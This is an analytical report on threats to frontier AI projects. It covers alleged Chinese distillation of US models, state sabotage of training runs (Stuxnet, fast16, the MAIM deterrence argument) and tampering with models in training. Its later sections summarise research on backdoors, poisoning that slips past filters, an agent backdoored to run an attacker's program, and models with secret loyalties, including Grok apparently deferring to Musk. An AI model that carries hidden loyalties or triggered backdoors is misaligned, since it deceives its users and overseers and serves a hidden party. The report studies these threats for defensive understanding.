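The American government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September 2026, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges. They said the Chinese government probably knew about this, but did not say it had ordered it.

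The agencies describe a grey market of "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests on to American models while hiding the requests' origin. The Chinese companies allegedly also bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among teams of developers and switched automatically to another route whenever the model's developer blocked one. Moonshot, for example, allegedly used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, and Z.AI allegedly collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5.

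The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is the "core" of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But a company might collect answers on a huge scale because they are cheap and moderately useful. Measuring how much the answers helped would require training the same model with and without them. Only the accused companies could easily do that, and the agencies published no alternative measurement.

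A small amount of good data can have a large effect in post-training, even though a few billion tokens would be a tiny share of the trillions used to train a frontier model. DeepSeek reported in its R1 paper that about 800,000 selected examples, many of them written by R1, were enough to make much smaller models considerably better at reasoning. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek could therefore have mattered, although they were only about 1 per cent of the traffic Anthropic reported in February.

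Some of the agencies' details are also hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The list includes Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September, after the period the agencies give. None of these three could have contributed to the original R1 or V3. DeepSeek did release updated versions of both models during 2025, so the agencies may have grouped these under the original names, but they don't explain the discrepancy. It weakens their account of how DeepSeek built the original R1 more than it weakens the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models.

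The agencies also seem to have counted some things that are not covert distillation. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download and run. They also mention that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to develop its own software. That breaks Anthropic's regional restrictions but does not in itself train a copy. If the totals include this kind of use, they overstate the amount of distillation. MiniMax also allegedly tried to trick Claude Code into believing that it was a MiniMax product, which is harder to explain as ordinary programming.

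In July, American officials accused Moonshot of stealing intellectual property to build Kimi K3. Researchers objected that nobody had produced proof, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). The agencies have since named the model that Moonshot allegedly copied from, but they have not published data that would let those researchers check the accusation.

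China's embassy in Washington called the accusation a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and its foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and strength in science, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026). Neither responded to the specific claims about accounts and traffic. CNN also asked DeepSeek and Alibaba for comment, but its report included no answer from either.

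Based on the published evidence, several Chinese companies probably collected American models' answers on a large scale and took steps to hide it. It is much less certain that those answers account for most of their models' ability.

### Is it theft or a breach of terms?

Google's Threat Intelligence Group, a team of security analysts, calls distillation "a method of intellectual property theft". Anthropic was more careful in February. It called the extraction illicit and the accounts fraudulent, but the only rules it accused the labs of breaking were its own terms of service and regional restrictions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions for distillation that would "cross the line into IP theft", which implies that not all distillation is theft.

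The case against calling it theft is that the copier doesn't take the weights or code, only answers that the developer sells to anyone with an account. American law also generally allows people to study a product to work out how it functions. On this view, a customer who trains a rival model on the answers has broken a contract, and the remedy is to close the account or sue. The American companies are also in an awkward position to object, since they trained their own models on books and websites without asking most of the owners. Fortune (2026) framed the dispute as being about where theft ends and standard industry practice begins.

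The contract view fits open, paid use of a model better than it fits the conduct alleged here. American trade secret law treats misrepresentation as an improper way of obtaining a secret, and opening thousands of accounts under false names looks like misrepresentation. A court would still have to decide whether the model's answers contained a secret. The best candidate is probably reasoning that a developer hides from customers. In October 2026 the security firm Xint reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move such reasoning from one model to another and could have made distillation cheaper (Townsend, 2026, *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*). Someone who exploited a flaw like that would struggle to claim to be an ordinary customer.

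The label matters because a breach of contract is a private dispute that would be difficult to win against a company in China. If the American government treats distillation as theft, it can respond with sanctions and trade restrictions.

### What developers can do about distillation

The agencies recommend that developers monitor how customers use their models. Warning signs include a new account that immediately uses its full allowance, or a personal subscription with as much traffic as a large business. Anthropic has built software to recognise typical distillation prompts and groups of accounts that act together. It has also tightened identity checks in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers often exploited them. Monitoring has caught some campaigns, including MiniMax's, which Anthropic detected before MiniMax had released the model it was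 training.

Distillers respond by making their traffic look normal. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Lower limits per account would make distillation more expensive, but they would also inconvenience legitimate customers who use the model heavily.

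Developers can also subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers to make the data less useful for training. The agencies recommend this, and Anthropic is developing something similar. The distiller may not realise it has been caught, and so may not open new accounts. But the agencies also report that Chinese companies test the quality of the data they collect so that they can detect such measures. And if the developer suspects the wrong customer, an honest engineer or analyst will get worse answers without knowing it, which is arguably more harmful than having their account closed.

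Finally, the agencies recommend that model developers, cloud providers and resellers share what they see. A campaign spread across several services may look harmless to each of them. Sharing would also make it harder for a distiller to move from one developer to the next, which may already have happened. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that the two companies used answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic had strengthened its defences. Sharing is difficult because these developers compete with one another and useful warnings may contain customer information.

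None of these measures works well against a company that buys other people's saved conversations. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct attacks. The conversations may come from ordinary customers using the model normally, so the developer would have had no reason to block their accounts or alter the answers. The buyer may never have agreed to the developer's terms.

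Governments could still impose sanctions on the buyer. In April, when the White House set out its plans against distillation, Lawfare doubted that they would deter Chinese labs. China has since warned that it will take countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models.

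## How could AI projects be sabotaged, and would a state do it?

A state that can't steal or copy a rival's model can still try to keep the rival from finishing one. It could attack the site, the chips, the training software or the calculations themselves. Nobody has publicly shown that a government has done this to a frontier developer, so the evidence comes from related cases. ByteDance accused an intern of disrupting its model training, and Iranian drones hit commercial data centres in the Gulf. Two pieces of malware also interfered with nuclear work, one in Iran and the other probably there too.

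### What a saboteur could attack

A data centre cannot run without electricity and cooling, and much of the equipment that provides them stands outside the main building or belongs to a utility company. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that large transformers, for example, can take years to replace. An attacker could also start before the site opens, while contractors come and go and people still expect faults.

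Someone in the supply chain could tamper with chips or network parts so that they fail early, or disrupt the factory that makes them. The damage from an attack on a factory would be hard to limit to the intended target, because only a handful of companies make the chips that can run frontier models, and the attacker's own country may depend on the same companies.

The training software is a more precise target. A frontier run divides one calculation among all its chips, while a control program saves progress, detects failing chips and restarts the work without them. Hendrycks and colleagues list this fault-handling software as a possible target. If an attacker impaired it, every ordinary fault would delay the run longer, and the attacker wouldn't have to cause any of the faults.

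The hardest attack to notice would make some of the arithmetic wrong without crashing anything, so nobody would have an obvious reason to investigate. The developer would pay for the whole training run and get a worse model, much as if someone had tampered with its data or weights.

### Why sabotage can look like bad luck

Large training runs often break down. Meta reported in its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models that a run on about 16,000 chips stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Engineers attributed about 78 per cent of these stoppages to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. They attributed six to chips that had produced wrong numbers without signalling an error.

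An attacker who caused one extra stoppage a day in that run would have raised the total by about 13 per cent, and a busy engineering team might well have blamed the increase on a bad batch of chips. A cluster of 100,000 chips with the same failure rate per chip would have nearly 50 stoppages a day, and one more would be almost impossible to notice.

But sabotage that is small enough to hide may also be too small to matter. Meta's 54-day run was doing useful work more than 90 per cent of the time, despite all the stoppages. If the extra stoppages were no worse than usual, they would have delayed it by less than a day. To cause a delay of months, an attacker has to cause far more failures than usual, or far worse ones, and people will then look for the cause.

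A saboteur therefore has good reason to degrade the quality of the finished model. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the results of a training run are hard to predict even without bugs, which gives an attacker cover. Banerjee and Aarne, by contrast, think that sabotage of a model's abilities is relatively easy to detect through benchmarks and performance monitoring. Benchmarks should reveal a disappointing model, but the developer won't be able to tell from them whether the cause was an attacker or a bad idea. Developers use small runs to forecast how a large one should go, so a big shortfall would stand out. These forecasts are less reliable when the developer is trying a new method, as frontier companies often do.

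### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered" with model training. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports ByteDance's claim that he tampered with a research project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources.

Rumours on Chinese social media described a much bigger case, with 8,000 chips involved and losses in the tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called those figures "seriously exaggerated" and denied any effect on its commercial projects or large models, according to *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024). The article's headline still states $10 million in damage as fact, although the number came from the social media posts.

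In November ByteDance sued the former intern in Beijing for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) noted that Chinese companies often sue employees, but that suing an intern for so much is unusual. According to the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, a court accepted the case, and the intern repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the company's investigations. No ruling appears to be public.

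The sum claimed in the lawsuit is probably a better guide to the damage than the rumours, but ByteDance had reason to understate the damage in October, when it was reassuring customers, and to overstate it in November, when it was asking a court for money. If its allegations are true, a junior employee with a grudge disrupted training over two months using ordinary access. Nothing suggests that a government was involved, but one could recruit someone in the same position. That person would have more reason than an angry intern to keep the damage small and make it look accidental.

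### Malware that gave engineers wrong answers

The best precedents for state sabotage of a technical project come from the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The journalist Kim Zetter's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* describes Stuxnet as a virus that the United States and Israel created to damage Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. A Dutch mole installed it in autumn 2007. It raised the pressure in the centrifuges and made them spin out of control while showing the operators normal readings. The damage was gradual so that engineers would struggle to find the cause. Nobody discovered the virus for about three years, until it spread beyond the enrichment plant and made other computers crash.

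In April 2026 the security firm SentinelOne published the first analysis of another piece of malware, whose components date from 2005. According to SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026), the malware altered engineering software as the computer loaded it and introduced small, systematic errors into the results. It also copied itself to other computers on the same network, so an engineer who repeated a suspicious calculation on a colleague's machine would get the same wrong answer.

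Symantec's *Fast16* then identified two of the target programs, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The malware acted only in full-scale simulations of high explosives, and only once the simulated material became denser than uranium can get outside an imploding bomb. From then on, it reported pressures lower than the true ones. An engineer would probably have concluded that the design had failed. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, told Zetter Zero Day that the effect would have been "to waste time, resources, and lower the overall morale of the program".

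Symantec found code for up to ten versions of the simulation software. The attackers seem to have added support for an older version after a newer one, perhaps because the engineers had gone back to the older one when their results looked wrong. If so, the attackers were still monitoring the engineers and adapted to the change.

Much of the story is inference. Symantec doesn't know how the engineers reacted or how much time they lost. Albright says the timing and the focus on uranium point to Iran, but he can't rule out North Korea or Syria. In a leaked file, the US National Security Agency told its operators to carry on if they came across fast16, which suggests the agency or an ally made it. SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, apparently counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010, but Zetter argues the two were contemporaries because Stuxnet's makers were registering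 internet domains for it in November 2005.

Even so, fast16 is the closest known precedent for an attack on the correctness of AI training. Like AI training, the calculations it targeted were long and expensive, and nobody knew the right answer in advance. SentinelOne says that checking the results on a separate system would have defeated the malware. An AI developer could similarly recompute a small sample of training steps on isolated machines. This check would be imperfect because chips working in parallel often add numbers in a slightly different order, so even untampered runs can give slightly different results. An attacker could try to make changes small enough to pass as this normal variation.

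In other ways an AI developer is a harder target. Neural networks tolerate a fair amount of random error, so the attacker would need errors that consistently push in a harmful direction. A frontier developer may also change its training code every day. The makers of fast16 needed up to ten variants to keep up with commercial software that its users updated fairly often. Malware that precise would soon go out of date at an AI developer unless the attacker had a steady source inside the company.

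### Strikes on data centres, and campaigns against them

A state at war doesn't need to hide its sabotage. In early March 2026, drones struck several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military.

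Six months later Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones, which are separate groups of data centres. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Most of the affected customers had by then moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) described the outages as a test of the Gulf's multibillion-dollar ambitions.

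In July, Iranian state-linked media announced that the Guards had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, and TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported that the Guards claimed to have used cruise missiles. In September statements quoted by Haranas, Amazon dated the disruption to March and did not mention missiles, so the July claim remains unconfirmed.

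These attacks hit ordinary cloud services, and Iran did not present them as an attempt to slow anyone's AI development. They are still good evidence that large data centres are fragile. Drones were enough to put some of Amazon's out of action for half a year, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had written about defending data centres from hypersonic missiles.

A government could also try to stop data centres before anyone builds them, by secretly funding protests or running fake local accounts. Most opposition, though, comes from residents who worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and who object by lawful means. A farm town in Michigan voted down a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, but construction began weeks later, according to Fortune. A rival government may welcome such a vote, and may even spread news of it, but that doesn't make the voters its agents. An accuser would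 need evidence of hidden payments, instructions or false identities to show a covert campaign. Without that standard, a developer could dismiss any local opponent as a foreign saboteur.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

States have sabotaged technical projects before, but mainly ones involving weapons. Would a state take the same risks to stop an AI project in peacetime?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think a state would sabotage a rival's AI project. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI when they wrote. They argue that any state making an aggressive bid for AI dominance should expect sabotage from its rivals, and that this expectation could deter all states from trying. They call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

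Their argument starts with why a rival would fear a state that is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. That state might lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate other states, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines or building an effective missile shield. The rival doesn't have to work out which is more likely, because its survival is at risk either way.

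The rival may also have little time to act. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working at once. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A state that waited to see the results might be too late to respond.

They describe a ladder of possible responses:

1. **Espionage**, such as reading a developer's internal messages or getting into its staff's phones.
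2. **Covert sabotage**, such as quietly degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. They also put the theft of weights on this step.
3. **Overt cyberattacks** on data centres or their power plants, and the deletion of code.
4. **Physical attacks** on the same targets, which they think are probably unnecessary.
5. **Broader hostilities**, including attacks on many data centres or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

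According to Hendrycks and colleagues, MAIM already describes the situation of the AI superpowers, because sabotage is relatively easy and preventing it is very hard. But they don't expect the standoff to stay stable by itself. Each side has to know that the other is willing to attack, and both need the same understanding of the steps of escalation, so that neither mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. In their view, states need precise cyberweapons so that they don't have to use missiles, and should build large data centres far from cities. States also need a way to tell a dangerous project from a data centre that only serves customers, and they have to keep large stocks of chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, whom the threat of sabotage may not deter.

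The argument depends heavily on a lead in AI being sudden and permanent. If the lead is likely to be temporary, the rival has much less reason to risk a conflict. The rival may also benefit from the project it would attack. If American officials are right about distillation, several Chinese companies rely on American models to improve their own, and a successful attack on American developers would cut off that supply. That should make China more patient, at least until it believes the leading developer is about to pull away and stop sharing its best models.

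### When sabotage would pay

As a simplified example, suppose a rival deciding whether to sabotage another state's project expects to lose 100 if the project succeeds, and thinks the chance of that is 0.4. Its expected loss is 100 × 0.4 = 40. Sabotage would bring retaliation that causes the rival a loss of 15.

If sabotage cuts the chance of success to 0.2, the expected loss falls to 20. The rival gains 20, pays 15 and comes out 5 ahead, so it attacks. Now suppose that the project has good backups, and the same attack cuts the chance only to 0.3. The rival gains 10 and pays 15, so it doesn't attack. In general, if L is the loss, p and q are the chances of it before and after the attack, and R is the cost of retaliation, sabotage pays when

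L × (p − q) > R.

With these numbers, sabotage has to cut the chance of success by more than 0.15 to be worthwhile.

Backups protect the project in this example by making attacks pointless, even though they don't block them. But this result depends on the other numbers staying the same. If the rival thinks it has only a 50 per cent chance of being caught, its expected loss from retaliation falls to 7.5, and the attack becomes worthwhile again. The rival might also consider an open strike instead of a quiet attack, which would cut the project's chance of success to 0.05 but bring a loss of 30 from retaliation.

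| Rival's option | Chance of success afterwards | Expected loss avoided | Expected retaliation | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet sabotage, poor backups | 0.2 | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Quiet sabotage, good backups | 0.3 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Same, with a 50% chance of being caught | 0.3 | 10 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Open strike despite backups | 0.05 | 35 | 30 | 5 |

The size of the loss the rival fears matters just as much. If it came to expect a loss of 200, quietly sabotaging a project with good backups would gain it 20, and it would attack even if it was certain to face retaliation. So backups that are good enough to deter the rival today may not be enough once AI is much more powerful.

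These numbers are invented, and real governments would have only rough guesses for any of them. Their guesses might also differ widely. A project's leaders may think they have a 5 per cent chance of achieving superintelligence while a frightened rival puts it at 40 per cent, and the rival will use its own estimate to decide whether to attack.

### Objections to MAIM

A state can only respond to progress it can see. Satellites can photograph a data centre, but they can't reveal a better training method or a model that a company keeps for its own researchers. A state may therefore act too late, or misread the signs and attack a harmless project.

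In response, Hendrycks and colleagues propose more spying and more openness. They write that an undisclosed flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Hacktron found a route into OpenAI's code in three days, which suggests that this isn't much of an exaggeration. They also want states to accept inspections, perhaps by AI systems that would examine a site and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model. They admit that this is speculative. Spying and inspections would help, but neither could remove developers' own uncertainty about how capable their next model will be.

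Developers could also disperse their computing across many sites so that no single attack would stop them. The Gulf strikes give this objection some support, since most of Amazon's customers carried on elsewhere. But a frontier training run is harder to move than a company's database, because its chips have to exchange results constantly. Even a developer with copies of the weights all over the world might have nowhere to continue the run. Justin Copie, who runs an Amazon partner company, told Haranas after the strikes that computing capacity is scarcer than people realise. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that most AI computing is in large data centres, but they accept that development may eventually need less centralisation and fewer resources. They again propose inspection for that period. Sabotage would probably be much less useful by then.

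Another objection is that sabotage causes only a short delay, because the researchers keep their knowledge and the developer can restore its backups. Stuxnet and fast16 didn't end Iran's nuclear programme either, but according to Zetter, both were meant to slow it long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. Hendrycks and colleagues have a similar purpose. They expect the standoff to postpone superintelligence but don't intend it to last for decades. While it lasts, states that want the benefits of more capable AI have a reason to agree on verification.

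That is a reasonable answer if negotiations are possible. If they aren't, the attacker has to keep attacking while the defender learns from each attempt. Suspicion could extend the delay, though. After Iran discovered Stuxnet, its engineers lost confidence in their computers and equipment. An AI company that found one corrupted training run might have to recheck all its recent work, which could take longer than repairing the damage.

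The most serious problem is escalation, because deterrence and secrecy work against each other. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, but quiet sabotage succeeds by looking like an accident. A developer that blames a failed run on bad chips will buy new ones and try again, unaware that it was warned. The opposite mistake is more dangerous, because a state that expects sabotage could take an ordinary failure for an attack and retaliate. Such failures are frequent, and Meta's run had nearly eight a day.

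Hendrycks and colleagues hope that a ladder of responses known to both sides would prevent such misunderstandings. This would help with an open cyberattack on a cooling system, but much less with covert sabotage, because the victim has to know that an attack has happened before it can place it on the ladder. They also warn that the difficulty of tracing cyberattacks raises the risk of escalation between great powers, and the attacks they propose would have the same problem. The Gulf strikes provide little evidence about this risk, because Iran was already at war with the United States when it launched them.

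MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning than as a source of stability. A state that believed its rival was about to gain permanent dominance would have a strong motive for sabotage, and fast16 and Stuxnet suggest it could find the means. It is much less clear that the prospect of sabotage would persuade either side to hold back.

### Would strong defences steady a standoff or upset it?

Hendrycks and colleagues think that heavily fortifying data centres would undermine deterrence between states, and they compare it to missile defence in the Cold War. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against ballistic missiles, because a country that could block a counterattack might be tempted to strike first. Similarly, a state whose data centres nobody could disable might feel free to race for superintelligence, and its rival might attack before the fortifications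 were ready. Even rumours of fortification could be dangerous, so they want states to agree not to attempt it.

They also doubt that burying a data centre deep underground would work. It could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the site and adding chips later would be difficult, and the site would remain vulnerable to hackers and insiders throughout.

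But Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to protect their weights from terrorists and rogue states. This is hard to do without also obstructing the rival whose access is supposed to keep the standoff stable, because a control that stops a terrorist's recruit from copying the weights will also stop a Chinese or American intelligence officer. The conflict is smaller than it looks, since a rival doesn't need the weights to stop a project. It can attack the power supply, which access controls inside the company won't protect.

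However, stronger security would make it harder for a rival to see what the developer is doing, which is probably the most plausible way for defences to upset a standoff. In the example above, the rival attacks because it believes the project has a 0.4 chance of success. If new security measures cut off its spies, it may assume the worst and raise that estimate. A state that secures its projects against espionage may therefore need to show what they are for in some other way, such as by allowing inspections.

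Defences that identify attackers should make relations between rival states more stable. Good records of who changed the code, and independent checks of the calculations, make it more likely that a saboteur will be caught, which gives rivals more reason to avoid covert sabotage. They also help a developer recognise a real accident, so that its government doesn't retaliate against a country that did nothing. Rivals have little reason to fear these measures, because they don't make the project harder to stop by force.

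Backups remove the reward for a small attack, but they may lead a desperate rival to consider a larger one. That risk matters for how a state would protect a project close to superintelligence, but it doesn't justify companies leaving themselves open to sabotage now, when the intruder could just as easily be an angry employee or a criminal, neither of whom is part of any balance between states.

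## How could an attacker tamper with a model during training?

Unlike a saboteur, someone who subverts a model needs the project to succeed. Researchers have built many subverted models in experiments, most of them far smaller than frontier models. There is no public evidence that a state has subverted a frontier model.

### Why no line of code has to look wrong

An attacker can change a model's behaviour by planting text in its training data. The training software adjusts the model's weights to fit whatever text it receives, so it still works as its programmers intended when some of that text is planted. To make ordinary software misbehave, an attacker has to change its instructions, and a reviewer can read the change. But planted text leaves only a slightly different set of billions of weights, none of which means anything on its own.

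Most of the experiments involve a *backdoor*, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a model might learn from a few documents to write nonsense after a certain odd phrase. Clean documents almost never contain the phrase, so training on them does little to remove the behaviour. The developer's tests don't contain it either, so the model passes them.

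### What an altered model might do

The simplest change is to make a model perform worse. Banerjee and Aarne rank this among the easiest attacks, and benchmarks would usually reveal it.

A political slant is more useful to an attacker. For example, a model might favour the Chinese Communist Party in everything it writes about China. Researchers have given models such preferences in experiments. Banerjee and Aarne consider a slant the least worrying form of subversion because it shows up whenever an evaluator asks enough questions about the subject. Removing a slant is harder than detecting it, because nobody can easily trace it to particular examples among trillions of words, and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A slant is also weak evidence of an attack, because the public web is full of slanted text that nobody planted to influence a model.

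Backdoors are more dangerous because they can stay dormant during testing. Researchers have demonstrated them many times, with triggers ranging from a single word to a style of writing. The most alarming versions are still forecasts, such as Banerjee and Aarne's imagined coding model that writes subtle security flaws only when it recognises American government software. Nobody has shown that poisoned web pages can produce a backdoor that adapts to its surroundings like this.

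A secret loyalty is potentially the most serious form of tampering. Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use the term *principal* for the hidden party that such a model serves. In the broadest version, the model would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own way to help the principal. No one has built that version, and Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of the time lacked the intelligence and situational awareness it would need. Researchers have built a narrow loyalty, which appears only in certain situations, in the laboratory.

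*A research agenda for secret loyalties* (2026), a summary of the work by Kwon and colleagues, reports that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This resembled a secret loyalty, but xAI said it was unintended. If so, it wasn't one, because someone has to instil a secret loyalty on purpose, but it shows that a model can defer to one person without its developer planning it.

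### Poisoning the public web

An attacker can poison public web pages without access to the developer's systems. But Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker can't control whether the text gets past the filters or has the intended effect.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, often 0.1 per cent. That would have made large models harder to poison than small ones, because large models train on far more text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.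 The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

The attack worked with 250 poisoned documents at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It did not work with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent.

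At this scale, it matters a great deal whether an attacker needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed percentage of the training data. To control 0.1 per cent of those 260 billion tokens, an attacker would need about 155,000 documents of the same length. For a training set of 100 trillion tokens, the attacker would need about 60 million. If 250 documents are enough in both cases, a larger training set only gives the attacker more places to put them and the defender more text to search.

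A fixed count also makes filtering harder. If k poisoned documents have to reach the model and a filter catches a share r of them, the attacker has to plant

k / (1 − r).

If 250 planted documents must get past a filter that catches 99.9 per cent of them, the attacker has to plant 250,000. Producing that many would be a lot of work for one person, but probably not for a government with software to write them. Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation for a hypothetical model trained on 100 trillion tokens, and find that the planted text would be less than 0.001 per cent of the total.

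That calculation extrapolates far beyond the evidence, because the hypothetical model is nearly 400 times the size of the largest model Souly and colleagues trained. Gibberish is also easy to teach and of little use to a spy. The team did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

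In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives clean post-training. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which they had poisoned 0.1 per cent. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

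The researchers tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The other was a company's name in a file path, which would already be on the target's computers. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every test task and counted a success if any attempt produced the malicious command.

| Model size (parameters) | Success with the company name | Success with the rare string |
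|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they did as well on ordinary benchmarks as unpoisoned agents did. The planted documents read like normal technical writing, so a filter has little to detect.

The results are worrying, but they don't show that 250 web pages could hijack a commercial agent. At 0.1 per cent, Hu and colleagues planted roughly half a million documents. When they cut this to 2,500 and used the rare string, the largest model's success rate fell to 1.4 per cent, though this comes from a single training run. All three sizes also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their percentage. The success rate clearly rises with model size from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters,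 but frontier models are far larger, and Hu and colleagues lacked the resources to test whether the rise continues.

An attacker might still be able to plant that much. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that someone could poison about 0.27 per cent of a widely used training set by manipulating Wikipedia. That figure is an upper limit, and Wikipedia's editors and the developer's filters would have many chances to catch an attempt on that scale.

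The only reported case outside a laboratory is Pliny the Liberator's poisoning of DeepSeek R1. Banerjee and Aarne present it as proof that such attacks are already happening, but they cite an account that Pliny co-wrote. Outsiders can't check whether Pliny's text was in R1's training data, because DeepSeek hasn't released the data. There is also no copy of R1 trained without the text to compare it with, and the safety restrictions of such a copy might have been just as easy to bypass. The controlled experiments are much better evidence that the method can work.

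### Poisoning post-training data

Poisoning post-training data usually takes an insider or a compromised supplier, but it is more precise than poisoning the web. An insider can study the filters and perhaps see how the model turns out. There are also fewer stages of training left that might weaken the effect.

A simple backdoor attack leaves the trigger visible in the training data. When *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested basic filters on such a dataset as a check, the filters caught every poisoned example. The paper's own attack was much harder to filter. The researchers instructed one model to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, while it wrote short answers to everyday requests. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it, then trained other models on the rest. To a reader, the remaining answers look like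 data for teaching a model to be concise.

The other models picked up the preference anyway. Draganov and colleagues then tried 11 ways of cleaning the data. In one, they told a filtering model exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted, but it still removed only 1 to 6 per cent of the poisoned examples. For comparison, they trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed, and it named Reagan 80 per cent of the time when asked for its favourite in various categories. The figure was still 64 per cent after the informed filter and 60 per cent after another model had reworded every answer.

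These experiments used a commercial model much more capable than the ones Souly and colleagues trained. But in most of the experiments, the attackers had written the entire dataset. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. Poisoning 2,000 examples out of 5,000 had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 out of 10,000.

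This and the finding about 250 documents can both be true because they concern different attacks. A backdoor depends on a phrase that clean data rarely contain, so adding more clean data hardly interferes with it. A general preference affects answers to ordinary questions, and clean answers to similar questions probably weaken it. If that explanation is right, mixing in trustworthy data would defend fairly well against a general preference but poorly against a backdoor.

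A filter that checks each training example separately will also miss an attack in which every example is harmless and only the combination does harm. According to Banerjee and Aarne, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that a model can learn both a trigger and the behaviour attached to it from examples that contain neither.

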